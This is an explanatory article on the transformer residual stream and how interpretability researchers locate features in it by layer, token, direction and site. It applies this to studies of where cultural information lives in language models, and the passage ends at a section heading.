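# The residual stream in transformers: how features are located in it, and what that shows about where cultural information lives

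## What the residual stream is

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's AI assistants. It takes in text and scores every possible next piece. Inside the network, each piece of the text has its own list of numbers (a vector), and every stage of the network adds to those numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, call this vector the residual stream. To find out whether a model represents a country, a custom or a social norm, they usually measure the vector or change it.

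### From text to scores

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of tokens, and a table that gives each token a starting vector, called its embedding. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers. It also added a pattern to each embedding to mark the token's place in the text, since nothing else in the network would distinguish one word order from another.

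The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the 2017 model and several dozen in most current ones. Each layer has two sublayers.

The attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel, and each lets one token's vector draw on the vectors of other tokens. Within a head, three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a raw score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, and a last matrix maps the result back to the full width of the token's vector. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

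The other sublayer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one token at a time. It expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the 2017 model), applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative values to zero, and projects the result back down. Within a layer, every token passes through the same MLP weights, but each layer has its own weights.

The unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each vocabulary token, comes after the last layer. Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the final vector, and a softmax over all the logits gives the probabilities for the next token.

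### Where the residual connection came from

Each of the two sublayers adds its output to the vector it received. This technique is older than the transformer. The long short-term memory network, a 1997 design for processing sequences, kept a memory that it updated by addition. Residual connections became popular in 2015 as a fix for a training problem in image recognition.

Adding layers to a good shallow network should not make it worse, because the added layers could simply pass their input through unchanged. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that training did not reach this solution. Their plain 34-layer image classifier made more errors than their 18-layer one, 28.54% against 27.94%. Its error was also higher on the training images, which rules out overfitting. They then had each block of layers learn a correction to its input. Where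 a plain block outputs $F(x)$, a residual block outputs $F(x) + x$, because a connection around the block's layers carries $x$ forward. To leave the input unchanged, the layers only have to make $F(x)$ zero. With these connections, which added no parameters, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for the 18-layer version. Highway networks, published at about the same time, had similar connections controlled by learned gates. Residual connections have no gates, so they always carry $x$ forward.

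A few months later, the same group's *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that if only addition happens along the path, the vector at any deep layer equals the vector at any shallower layer plus the sum of the outputs of the blocks in between. In a plain network, ignoring nonlinearities, the shallower vector is instead multiplied by a long series of matrices. The group also tested changes to the path in a 110-layer network that classified small images with 6.61% error. Halving both the carried vector and the block's output at every step raised the error to 12.35%. Putting a normalisation step after each addition raised it to 8.17%, while moving normalisation and nonlinearity to the start of each block lowered it to 6.37%.

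The first transformer nonetheless applied normalisation to the residual stream itself. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In the 2017 design, each sublayer produced $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$, an arrangement now called post-normalised. The normalisation after each addition therefore rescaled everything that earlier sublayers had contributed. *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (2019) reports that newer implementations had moved the normalisation to the input of each sublayer, so that it no longer changes the vector carried from one sublayer to the next.

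*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) clarified why this helps. At the start of training, a post-normalised transformer has large expected gradients near its output, so it needs a warm-up period with a tiny learning rate. Without warm-up, the paper's German-to-English translation model reached a BLEU score (a standard measure of translation quality) of 8.45, compared with about 34 with warm-up. Pre-normalised transformers trained well without warm-up. They do need an additional normalisation just before the unembedding, which causes a difficulty discussed below.

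Most language models since GPT-2 have followed the pre-normalised pattern, though the kind of normalisation has changed. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries without subtracting the mean. Engineers moved the normalisation to make models easier to train. As a by-product, the move left only addition between one layer and the next, and interpretability research has relied on this since.

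### One sum per token, and a grid of states

Call the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token a state, and write $x^{(l)}_t$ for the state that enters layer $l$ at token $t$. A pre-normalised layer updates it like this:

$$x^{(l+1)}_t = x^{(l)}_t + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}_t + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}_t$$

The attention term depends on the states at token $t$ and at earlier tokens. The MLP term depends only on the state at token $t$ after the attention term has been added, $x^{(l)}_t + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}_t$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore write the update in two steps in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field. The formula leaves out normalisation, which *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) includes. The only difference is that each sublayer receives a normalised copy of the state, while the state itself is carried forward without normalisation.

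Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives, for a model with $L$ layers numbered from 0,

$$x^{(L)}_t = x^{(0)}_t + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \left( \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}_t + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}_t \right)$$

The last state is the embedding plus everything that every sublayer has added. For a model of 32 layers, such as Llama-3.1-8B, that makes 65 vectors. The sum tends to get longer as it goes. If the sublayer outputs were all of equal size and at right angles to one another, the size of the sum would grow with the square root of their number, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats this growth as a stability problem that large models have to control. It also means that an addition of a given size counts for less late in the network than early on. (Some recent architectures change the shape of the stream itself, and the equation above does not cover them.)

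All the states of one run form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token. In Pythia-70m, a small open model with six layers, a six-token phrase produces six columns and seven rows, counting the embeddings as the bottom row. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such columns to parallel rivers and stresses that information can cross between them only in the attention sublayers. The MLPs and the residual connections carry information up within a single column.

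This constrains where a piece of information can appear. Take the prompt "In Finnish mythology, what is the name of the supreme sky god?" The column above the question mark starts as the embedding of a question mark, which contains nothing about Finland. It can come to hold "Finnish" only if an attention head copies it from an earlier column, where it may already have merged with "mythology". A head in layer 10 reads only the states that enter layer 10. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an earlier token's column may therefore compute something in too high a layer for a later column's head to use, and the later column then has to compute it again.

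### Reading and writing

Most of this vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic. A sublayer reads from the stream by multiplying the state by an input matrix, which picks up some directions in the vector space and discards others. It writes to the stream by multiplying its result by an output matrix and adding the product to the state. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel through which all the layers exchange information, and the stream does no computing of its own.

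Because sublayers only add to the stream, what one writes stays there until a later write cancels it. A sublayer in layer 30 can therefore read what a sublayer in layer 5 wrote, with no help from the layers in between. Multiplying the earlier sublayer's output matrix by the later one's input matrix shows how strongly the two connect; Elhage and colleagues call the product "virtual weights". Attention heads can also write to separate subspaces, because a head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions while the stream has hundreds to tens of thousands. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of cancelling in MLP neurons whose output is close to the negative of what they read.

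Attention can be broken down the same way. The original description joins the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the operation into a sum, in which each head adds its own output to the residual stream. Within a head, the attention weights determine which tokens the information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what the head reads from those tokens and how it writes it at the destination. Researchers can study these two parts separately.

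Elhage and colleagues developed the framework on very small models, with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they called the missing MLPs a major weakness. They also set normalisation aside. The description of the residual stream as a sum still holds for large models, because it is algebra. But no one has had comparable success in working out what each term of the sum does in a large model.

In a plain network, each layer's output replaces its input, so a researcher who wants to know what the network represents at layer 12 looks at layer 12. In a transformer, most of what a state contains at layer 12 may have arrived at layer 3 and stayed, and every layer works in the same vector space as its neighbours. It therefore makes more sense to ask when something enters the stream, how long it stays there and which sublayers read it. The name "residual stream" also helps, because the older term,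 "embeddings", suggests that each vector describes its own token, while Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the stream often holds information about other tokens. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) says that the interpretation of trained transformers "generally rests on" being able to examine each component's contribution as a vector of its own.

A residual stream state is a sum, and the terms that went into it cannot be identified from the state alone. By the upper layers, it mixes dozens of them. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* therefore analyses the separate sublayer outputs, which it compares to tributaries of a river, and leaves aside the main stream, where the mixture is harder to analyse. These outputs are added together but are not independent, because the MLP reads what attention has just written. A different attention output would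 usually have led to a different MLP output.

### A stream with three dimensions

If we ignore normalisation for now, a toy model with one layer and a stream of three numbers shows how attention and the MLP update the stream. The current token has the embedding $(1, 0, 0)$. Attention adds $(0, 2, 0)$, which brings the state to $(1, 2, 0)$. The MLP reads that state and adds $(0, -1, 1)$, so the final state is $(1, 1, 1)$.

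The vocabulary has two tokens, A with the unembedding vector $(0, 1, 1)$ and B with $(1, 0, 2)$. Their dot products with the final state, called logits, are 2 for A and 3 for B, and a softmax turns these into probabilities of about 27% and 73%. Because the final state is the sum of the writes, each token's logit is the sum of the dot products of the individual writes with its unembedding vector.

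| Component | Vector | Adds to A | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Attention | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| MLP | (0, −1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Final state | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 3 |

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the general formula, which has a term for each attention sublayer, each MLP and the embedding. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) extends this breakdown to individual attention heads and neurons, and calls the method direct logit attribution.

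In the toy model, all of A's score comes from attention. A led B by 2 to 1 before the MLP's write, which put B ahead by 3 to 2. The MLP's entry in the column for A is zero because two changes cancel. The MLP subtracted 1 along the second axis, half of what attention had added there, and added 1 along the third. The table doesn't predict what would happen without attention. Deleting attention's row would take A down to 0 and leave B at 3, but only if the MLP still wrote $(0, -1, 1)$, and its input would have changed from $(1, 2, 0)$ to $(1, 0, 0)$. Direct logit attribution measures a component's direct effect on the score, and measuring effects that pass through later sublayers requires an experiment.

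The final normalisation also complicates the split. The root mean square of $(1, 1, 1)$ is 1, so RMSNorm with no learned scale would leave the toy model's final state as it is. If one more component writes a further $(1, 1, 1)$, the state becomes $(2, 2, 2)$, normalisation divides it by 2, and the scores are still 2 and 3. The new component has not changed the scores, but a split of the normalised state still assigns it 1 point for A and 1.5 for B. *READ* (2026) measures this problem in a video model that uses a mechanism called selective scan in place of attention. The part of the readout direction that could be used only through rescaling made up between 32% and 44% of the whole. Barez and colleagues defend leaving normalisation out because, for one fixed input, it does little more than multiply every contribution by the same number. That is a fair argument when explaining how a particular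 score came about, but it is less reliable for working out what would have changed the score.

Most evidence about what a stream holds comes from three operations on states:

- Reading a state means applying a classifier to it, or the unembedding itself, which as Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, point out works on a state from any layer.
- Replacing a state means putting in the state from a run on a different text and measuring how the output changes.
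- Adding to a state means inserting a chosen vector during the run: a further $(0, 2, 0)$ at the end of the toy model lifts A from 2 to 4, leaves B at 3, and so changes the prediction.

### What studies count as cultural information

Each of these operations needs something a researcher can score, rather than "culture" as such, and studies of culture in language models have chosen quite different things to score.

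One of them is a tradition label. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, took 27 roles from a standard index of folk-tale motifs, such as the supreme sky god or the sun god, and listed who fills each role in ten traditions, from Greek and Norse to Finnish and Mesopotamian. They gave models sentences containing a figure's name and role but not the culture's name, then tried to predict the figure's tradition from the states above the name. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. A classifier that sees only the spelling of the name gets 60%, so the label can often be predicted from what Greek or Japanese names, for example, look like.

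A country norm is a judgement about an act in a particular country, such as whether people there find it acceptable to wear shoes indoors. The right answer depends on both the act and the country. A residual stream state may let us read the country perfectly well and still contain no information about wearing shoes.

Survey values are numbers, typically the share of a country's respondents who agree with a statement in a poll such as the World Values Survey. They describe a population, so a single sentence from the model can't be judged right or wrong as a name can. Neighbouring countries and countries of similar wealth tend to answer alike, so a regression that predicts the numbers from a model's states may be relying on information about geography or income.

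*CulTrace* (2025) examines local knowledge, the kind tested in a quiz. It uses questions that name a culture and have single-term answers, and tracks what the model's states reveal at each layer as it answers. The model has to supply a fact about the given culture. The mythology sentences reverse this task by giving the name and leaving out the tradition.

Chelombitko and colleagues ran both tasks on the same figures. In all 18 of their models, the most common outcome was that the tradition could be read correctly from the states but the model answered with the wrong name. They compare their findings with those of CultureScope, a 2025 project that used questions about everyday cultural knowledge. CultureScope traced cultural bias to the representations themselves, where less documented cultures are entangled with dominant ones, while Chelombitko and colleagues trace it to the step from representation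 to output. They think both can be true of one model, and that the two projects plausibly disagree because they used different material and measured different things.

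## What fixes a feature's position in the stream

Two studies can also disagree about where a model holds cultural information because they use "where" differently. A full description of a feature's position has four parts:

- the layer range, meaning the run of consecutive layers at which the feature appears
- the token, meaning the column of the grid, such as the last token of a god's name or the question mark at the end of a prompt
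- the direction in the vector space along which states differ when the feature differs
- the site, meaning the exact point of measurement: before attention, between attention and the MLP, after the whole block, or at a sublayer's output before the addition

(Position in this sense has nothing to do with positional encoding, the pattern that marks the order of the words.)

Suppose that in a 32-layer model, after the blocks of layers 9 to 20, one direction at the last token of a figure's name separates Finnish figures from all others. If a report of this finding left out the token, the finding could just as well concern the question mark, which would imply that an attention head had copied the tradition there. Without the direction, the finding would mean only that Finnish and other states differ somehow, perhaps because Finnish names look different. If the report shortened the range to "layer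 12", readers would probably assume that layer 12 does something special. And if it didn't say that the states were taken after the blocks, nobody could tell whether the MLP of layer 9 helped to write the feature or only received it as input.

Layer numbers can mislead when comparing papers or models. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write $h_l$ for the state that enters layer $l$, while *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) uses it for the state that leaves layer $l$. "The state at layer 20" can therefore differ by one block between two papers. Layer 20 is also 62% of the way through a 32-layer model but only 25% of the way through an 80-layer one. When Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the layers of a shallow model to those of a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best, which is a decent reason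 to compare models by relative depth.

Measurements of the stream can differ depending on where within a layer it is recorded. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) records the stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP, and computes its effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads. At the paper's "bottleneck", attention raised the effective rank by about 5% and the MLP lowered it by about 7%. The signs were the same in all six combinations of two models and three datasets, though the uncertainty is wide (roughly 1% to 11% for attention). Measuring only after each block would show little more than the net change. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) labels the site between the sublayers with half numbers, so layer 12½ is the state after layer 12's attention and before its MLP.

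### Why a direction and not a coordinate

A state is a list of numbers. For most purposes, the individual numbers have no particular meaning, because we could change every number in the stream without changing what the model does.

Let $R$ be a rotation matrix, which preserves lengths and angles and satisfies $R^\top R = I$. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, including the embedding, so that each state $x$ becomes $Rx$. Then multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by $R^\top$ on its right, including the unembedding. What a sublayer reads is now

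$$(W_{\text{in}} R^\top)(R x) = W_{\text{in}}\, x,$$

exactly as before. Its hidden units and attention weights are therefore the same, and its write is the old write rotated by $R$. The argument repeats at each layer until the unembedding, where the second rotation again undoes the first and the logits come out unchanged.

The toy model from the previous section ended with the state $(1, 1, 1)$ and gave logits of 2 for A and 3 for B. Rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees changes the state to $(0, 1.41, 1)$, the unembedding vector of A to $(-0.71, 0.71, 1)$ and that of B to $(0.71, 0.71, 2)$. The logits are still 2 and 3, but the first coordinate of the state has gone from 1 to 0, and the vector that attention writes now has two nonzero coordinates instead of one. The angles between the vectors have not changed.

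Researchers say the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes its coordinate axes more meaningful than any other set of perpendicular directions. An MLP's hidden layer does have one, because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating the space before that step would change the result.

Normalisation complicates the argument slightly. RMSNorm divides by a length, which a rotation preserves, and its learned scale for each coordinate can be folded into the next matrix that reads from the stream. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes the component along the vector whose entries are all equal, and a rotation changes that vector's direction. Subtracting the mean from every write to the stream beforehand and using RMSNorm instead solves this.

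Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a trained 200-million-parameter model that used RMSNorm with a single scale. The model's loss was about 3.02 nats. Consistent with the theory, random rotations changed the loss by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

In practice, though, the coordinates of trained models are not arbitrary. Tim Dettmers had found "emergent outliers" in large transformers, coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in random directions, each would contribute only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length to any one coordinate, or 3% in a stream of 1,280 numbers. But Elhage and colleagues counted 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of their model. They also measured kurtosis, which describes how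 heavy a distribution's tails are and should be 3 if the axes are no different from other directions. It was far higher, and fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same states.

To find the cause, they first replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, but the outliers remained. To test whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was the cause, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the sublayers. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, and the outliers disappeared from the stream. When every read and write shared one rotation, the outliers appeared in the rotated coordinates where the sublayers computed. That left Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. They attributed the outliers to Adam only provisionally.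 In a follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, small language models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent had no privileged basis. This is good support, but the main experiment used a model of 12 million parameters trained on children's stories, and nobody trains large models that way.

Outliers matter here mainly because two states that share one can look similar for that reason alone. If one coordinate out of 1,280 is 20 times larger than the rest, and the rest are equal, it accounts for 24% of the state's squared length. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also reports that length is spread unevenly over the coordinates. The same paper found that, in seven models, states within a layer vary little in length, so they differ mostly in direction. The definition of position therefore includes direction but not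 length.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that the values of individual coordinates change smoothly from layer to layer. This is weaker evidence for coordinates than it seems, because each state is the previous state plus a write. The value along almost any direction should therefore change smoothly, whether or not that direction lies along an axis.

A feature's direction is also specific to one trained model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares independently trained transformers, the largest of them Pythia-70m, and reports that their streams differ by what amounts to a random rotation. Fitting that rotation on one batch of states was enough to carry feature directions from one model to another. The evidence comes from one independent author and small models, and an exactly random rotation would be hard to reconcile with the outliers. Either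 way, a list of numbers that picks out Finland in one model is useless in another until someone has matched the two spaces.

### More features than dimensions

Treating features as directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a state is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$x \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $f_j$ is how strongly the feature is active. Whether a text is about Finland may depend on its words in a very complicated way. The hypothesis covers only the last step, from the active features to the state. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argue that this format is natural for neural networks because most of their computation consists of matrix multiplications, and a sublayer can pick out a feature along a direction with one dot product.

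A stream of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model has to represent far more things than that. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network linearly representing more features than its activations have dimensions. Polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things, is a separate observation that superposition might explain.

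Superposition can work because few features are active at once. Mendoza-Smith treats recovering features from a state as a problem in compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a long list of mostly zeros from a shorter list of measurements. In one experiment, on the third layer of Pythia-70m, a sparse autoencoder (a trained dictionary of directions) describes each state of 512 numbers as a sum of at most 64 directions out of 4,096. The 64 and the 4,096 are settings of the experiment, so neither measures how many features the model has.

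Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in a model small enough to draw. It compresses a list of features into a short vector and reconstructs the list with

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and each column of $W$ is one feature's direction. They gave it five features and a vector of two numbers. When the features were usually active, the model represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it kept all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

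Suppose one of these five features is active with strength 1 and all five directions have length 1. The active feature's direction has a dot product of 0.31 with each of the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 with each of the two far ones. ReLU removes the negative values, and a slightly negative $b$ can remove the small positive ones, so the reconstruction is nearly right. If two features are active together, the errors add up, so the arrangement helps only when features are rarely active together.

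The paper also measures how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. In the pentagon the denominator is $1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2 = 2.5$, so each feature gets two fifths of a dimension. Two features that point in opposite directions get half a dimension each, three in a triangle get two thirds each, and four in a tetrahedron get three quarters. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features clustered at exactly these fractions. Elhage and colleagues thought this too elegant to be entirely general, and suspected that part of it was peculiar to the toy model. Features in a real model differ in importance and occur together, and there was no full theory of their geometry.

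Overlap between directions limits what a reading along one of them can show. Suppose a model's Finland and Estonia directions have a dot product of 0.3. A text about Estonia will then give a reading for Finland even if it never mentions Finland. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of only about 0.016, so an overlap of 0.3 is very unlikely to be chance. It might reflect something the two countries share, such as a Baltic coast, or how often articles name them together. Researchers therefore need to compare a culture's direction with those of its neighbours before claiming it represents that culture alone.

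### Features that need more than one direction

Some features need more than one dimension. The best-known case is the days of the week, which researchers have found arranged in a circle in several language models. If Sunday is at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1 and each later day is one seventh of a turn further on, Monday and Saturday both have the value 0.62 along the axis through Sunday, so that axis can't distinguish them. Another axis might give seven different values, but no single line can place every day at the same distance from the day before and the day after, so the feature takes up a plane. Counting three days ahead means turning by 154 degrees within that plane, which can't be done by adding the same vector to every day.

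This contradicts the version of the linear representation hypothesis in which every feature has one direction, but it is compatible with the version in which features have linear coordinates, of which the day of the week needs two. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what we take the features to be. They also built an example of a truly nonlinear representation that a network needs several layers to decode, though they expect such representations to be inefficient and therefore uncommon.

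Representing cultural information will often require several directions. The average states for ten mythological traditions can differ along as many as nine directions, a country's location on a map requires two, and its answers to a long survey could require many more. So "the culture direction" usually means either a subspace or a direction that separates one culture from the others in a particular study. A direction that separates Finnish from Greek figures might not separate Finnish from Estonian ones.

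### How long a write lasts

A sublayer's write stays in the sum, so a feature occupies an interval of layers. The interval can end when a later sublayer cancels the write or moves the information to another direction, or when later writes become larger than the original one.

To cancel a vector $w$, a sublayer has to write $-w$ at the right length. This is difficult because the sublayer receives a normalised copy of the state, without direct access to the state's length. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) argues that it may be easier for a model to make old information relatively small by writing larger vectors. The paper notes an exception at the first token, where the stream's length follows an irregular curve instead of growing steadily. The first token's column can't draw on any other token and is the same in every text that starts with the same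 marker, so its length is predictable.

Cancelling seems to happen elsewhere too. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each layer's write and the state it is added to in Llama 3.1 70B. A positive value suggests that the write strengthens what is already there, a negative value that it erases, and a value near zero that it adds something new. The similarity was near zero in the first layer and then mostly positive for a stretch. Writes in the rest of the first half of the network tended to erase, and around the middle they switched sharply to strengthening. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is rough. It misses new features that arrive together with an erasure, and superposition blurs the distinction. The results come from ten school mathematics problems, so they may not hold for questions about customs or gods.

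A sublayer can also read a feature along one direction, write it along another and cancel the original. The information is still in the column, but a researcher who tracks only the old direction will no longer find it.

Outgrowing has been measured more than the other cases. Heimersheim and Turner found that in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, the length of the state (its norm) grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, a factor of nearly 5. The norm also grew exponentially for long stretches in most of the other models they tried, though it fell at times in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

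Writes of constant size couldn't produce this growth, because the sum would then grow by a smaller percentage at each layer. Heimersheim and Turner also show that for the state to grow by 4.5%, the combined write from attention and the MLP must be at least 4.5% of the state's length, and that this minimum is enough only if the write points the same way as the state. A write at right angles to the state would have to be about 30% of its length. They traced much of the growth to the weights. The attention matrices in later layers are larger, and later MLPs produce larger outputs even for random inputs. They could only guess why training would lead to this.

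Newer work confirms the growth and treats it as a defect. *SiameseNorm* (2026) shows near-exponential growth in pre-normalised models and calls the result dilution, because deeper layers must learn ever larger outputs to have an effect. According to Figliolia and Millidge (2026) of Zyphra, in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages deeper layers from learning such outputs. They propose an architecture that controls each layer's relative effect. The norms in their ordinary models reached up to 120 times those in the new design, though that ratio depends on both designs. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the writes grew more slowly than the state. The writes' relative size dropped around the middle layers, most of all for attention, and rose again only in the last few.

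How quickly a write fades follows from the growth rate. Suppose a sublayer in layer $a$ writes a vector $w$, nothing later cancels it, and the state's norm grows by a factor $g$ per layer. At layer $b$ the vector is still $w$, but the state is $g^{\,b-a}$ times longer. The share of the state's length that $w$ represents is therefore

$$\frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\lVert x^{(b)} \rVert} = g^{-(b-a)} \, \frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\lVert x^{(a)} \rVert}.$$

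The middle column below uses the rate measured in GPT2-XL, and the other two show how much depends on it.

| Layers since the write | g = 1.02 | g = 1.045 | g = 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 64% | 39% |
| 20 | 67% | 41% | 15% |
| 30 | 55% | 27% | 6% |

If the stream's norm grows 4.5% per layer, a write loses half its relative size in about 16 layers. The growth rate isn't constant in real models, so the table gives only orders of magnitude.

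A write that has faded to a quarter of its relative size has less influence on what later sublayers compute, unless their weights compensate. But a researcher may still be able to read it just as easily, because a classifier trained at that layer can use weights four times as large. Other material along the same direction would make the classifier less accurate, but growth along other directions doesn't add any. *Representation of syntax in LLMs* (2026) supports this indirectly. Probes that recover the grammatical links between words did almost equally well on raw states (best score 0.7755) and normalised ones (0.7741), and differed noticeably only in the deepest layers, where norms rise sharply.

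The final normalisation has a similar effect. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) gives a formula for a model's log-odds in which the divisor depends on all the writes together, so a late write can shrink the effect of an early one without changing the early write itself.

### Connections between distant layers

The virtual weights introduced in the previous section can be written out. If $z$ is the activity of the hidden units in an MLP of layer $a$, its write is $W_{\text{out}}^{(a)} z$, and the part of layer $b$'s input that comes directly from it is

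$$\frac{1}{s_b}\, W_{\text{in}}^{(b)} W_{\text{out}}^{(a)} z,$$

where $s_b$ is the number by which RMSNorm divides the state at layer $b$. A rotation of the stream leaves the product of the two matrices unchanged, because $R$ and $R^\top$ meet in the middle and cancel, so virtual weights don't depend on the choice of coordinates at all. Norm growth enters through $s_b$, which makes the same virtual weight count for less the further up it ends.

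There are many such connections. An MLP typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2021) point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many units have written to the stream as it has dimensions, and as many again have yet to read from it. They took this as a reason to study the connections separately, since the stream's state mixes them all.

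Csordás and colleagues looked for direct connections between layers in a running model. They subtracted one layer's contribution to the stream from the input of each later layer, without letting the change spread, and measured how much the later layer's own contribution changed. Few pairs of layers were strongly connected, and some of those were not close together.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that being able to write a state as a sum doesn't guarantee that logit lenses or steering vectors will work, so researchers have to judge these methods by their results. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the state at layer 10, the state at layer 30 is not the old state plus $v$, because what the layers in between write also changes, and not in any simple proportion to $v$. The note also points out that an MLP whose input matrix covers the whole space discards nothing, so it can't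 be said to read only certain directions. Attention heads are narrower and do discard most of the space.

The objection seems right. Virtual weights describe the direct connection between two layers with everything else held fixed, while a real change also travels through the layers in between. But the reason for layer intervals still holds, because the original vector remains a term of the sum whatever later layers add.

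### Stored, present and used

The features described so far appear in the stream, which exists only while the model processes a text. The layers compute every state again for each new text. (In a long conversation, the software usually saves time by keeping the keys and values of earlier tokens, but these also come from the current text.) The information about Finnish mythology that a model keeps between texts must therefore be in its weights.

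Information can be in a model in three ways. It is stored if the weights encode it, present if someone can read it from an internal state during a run, and used if removing it would change the output.

A model can store a simple association without using any layers. Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying the unembedding by the embedding gives a table of which token tends to follow which, and that this direct path helps models continue "Barack" with "Obama". The association is stored in these two matrices and affects the stream only when "Barack" appears in a text.

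Information can be stored in the weights, present in the stream or used by the model without being all three. A model may store the name of the Finnish sky god, but a prompt about tax law never brings it into the stream. If a user describes the customs of an invented island, those customs are present in the states although no weight encodes them. Information can also be present without being used, which is one way to understand the most common result Chelombitko and colleagues found, in which the tradition was readable from the states but the model still gave the wrong name.

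We can also locate where the model uses a feature. In an experiment called residual erasure, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's state at one layer with an average state that contains nothing specific to the text, and measured how much the answer changed. On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, every token of the problem mattered until about the middle of the network, and erasing a token's state after that had little effect. The pattern was less clear for a question that required two steps of reasoning. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half barely affected the computation at later tokens, but it did affect the prediction at the current one. If questions about culture behave similarly, the model will use a country name from the middle of a prompt during the first half of its layers, though a probe might still find the country at that token in the last layer.

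In a model with 32 layers, "culture lives in layer 20" could therefore mean that cultural information is stored, present or used at that layer, and each claim needs different evidence.

If "cultural information lives in layer 20" is a claim about storage, it means that the layer's attention and MLP weights encode associations between cultures and facts. Changing those weights should then damage the model's cultural knowledge and leave most other knowledge intact. Measuring the states at layer 20 can't establish this, because the information in them may come from the weights of an earlier layer, such as layer 3.

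Saying that cultural information is present at layer 20 means that a classifier can predict the culture from the states there. It can probably do so at layers 19 and 21 too, because most of the state is the same. It would be more informative to know at which layer and token the classifier's accuracy first rises, and whether the researcher took the state before or after that layer's MLP wrote to the stream.

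As a claim about use, it means that changing the state at layer 20 changes the answer. The result will depend heavily on the token. Replacing the state in the column of the country's name may do nothing, because attention heads in lower layers have already copied the relevant information. Replacing it in the last column may change the answer completely. But that column carries everything the lower 20 layers have written there, so the experiment would show that the information passes through layer 20, even though the layer itself may have done nothing to it.

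## Models whose residual stream is not a single sum

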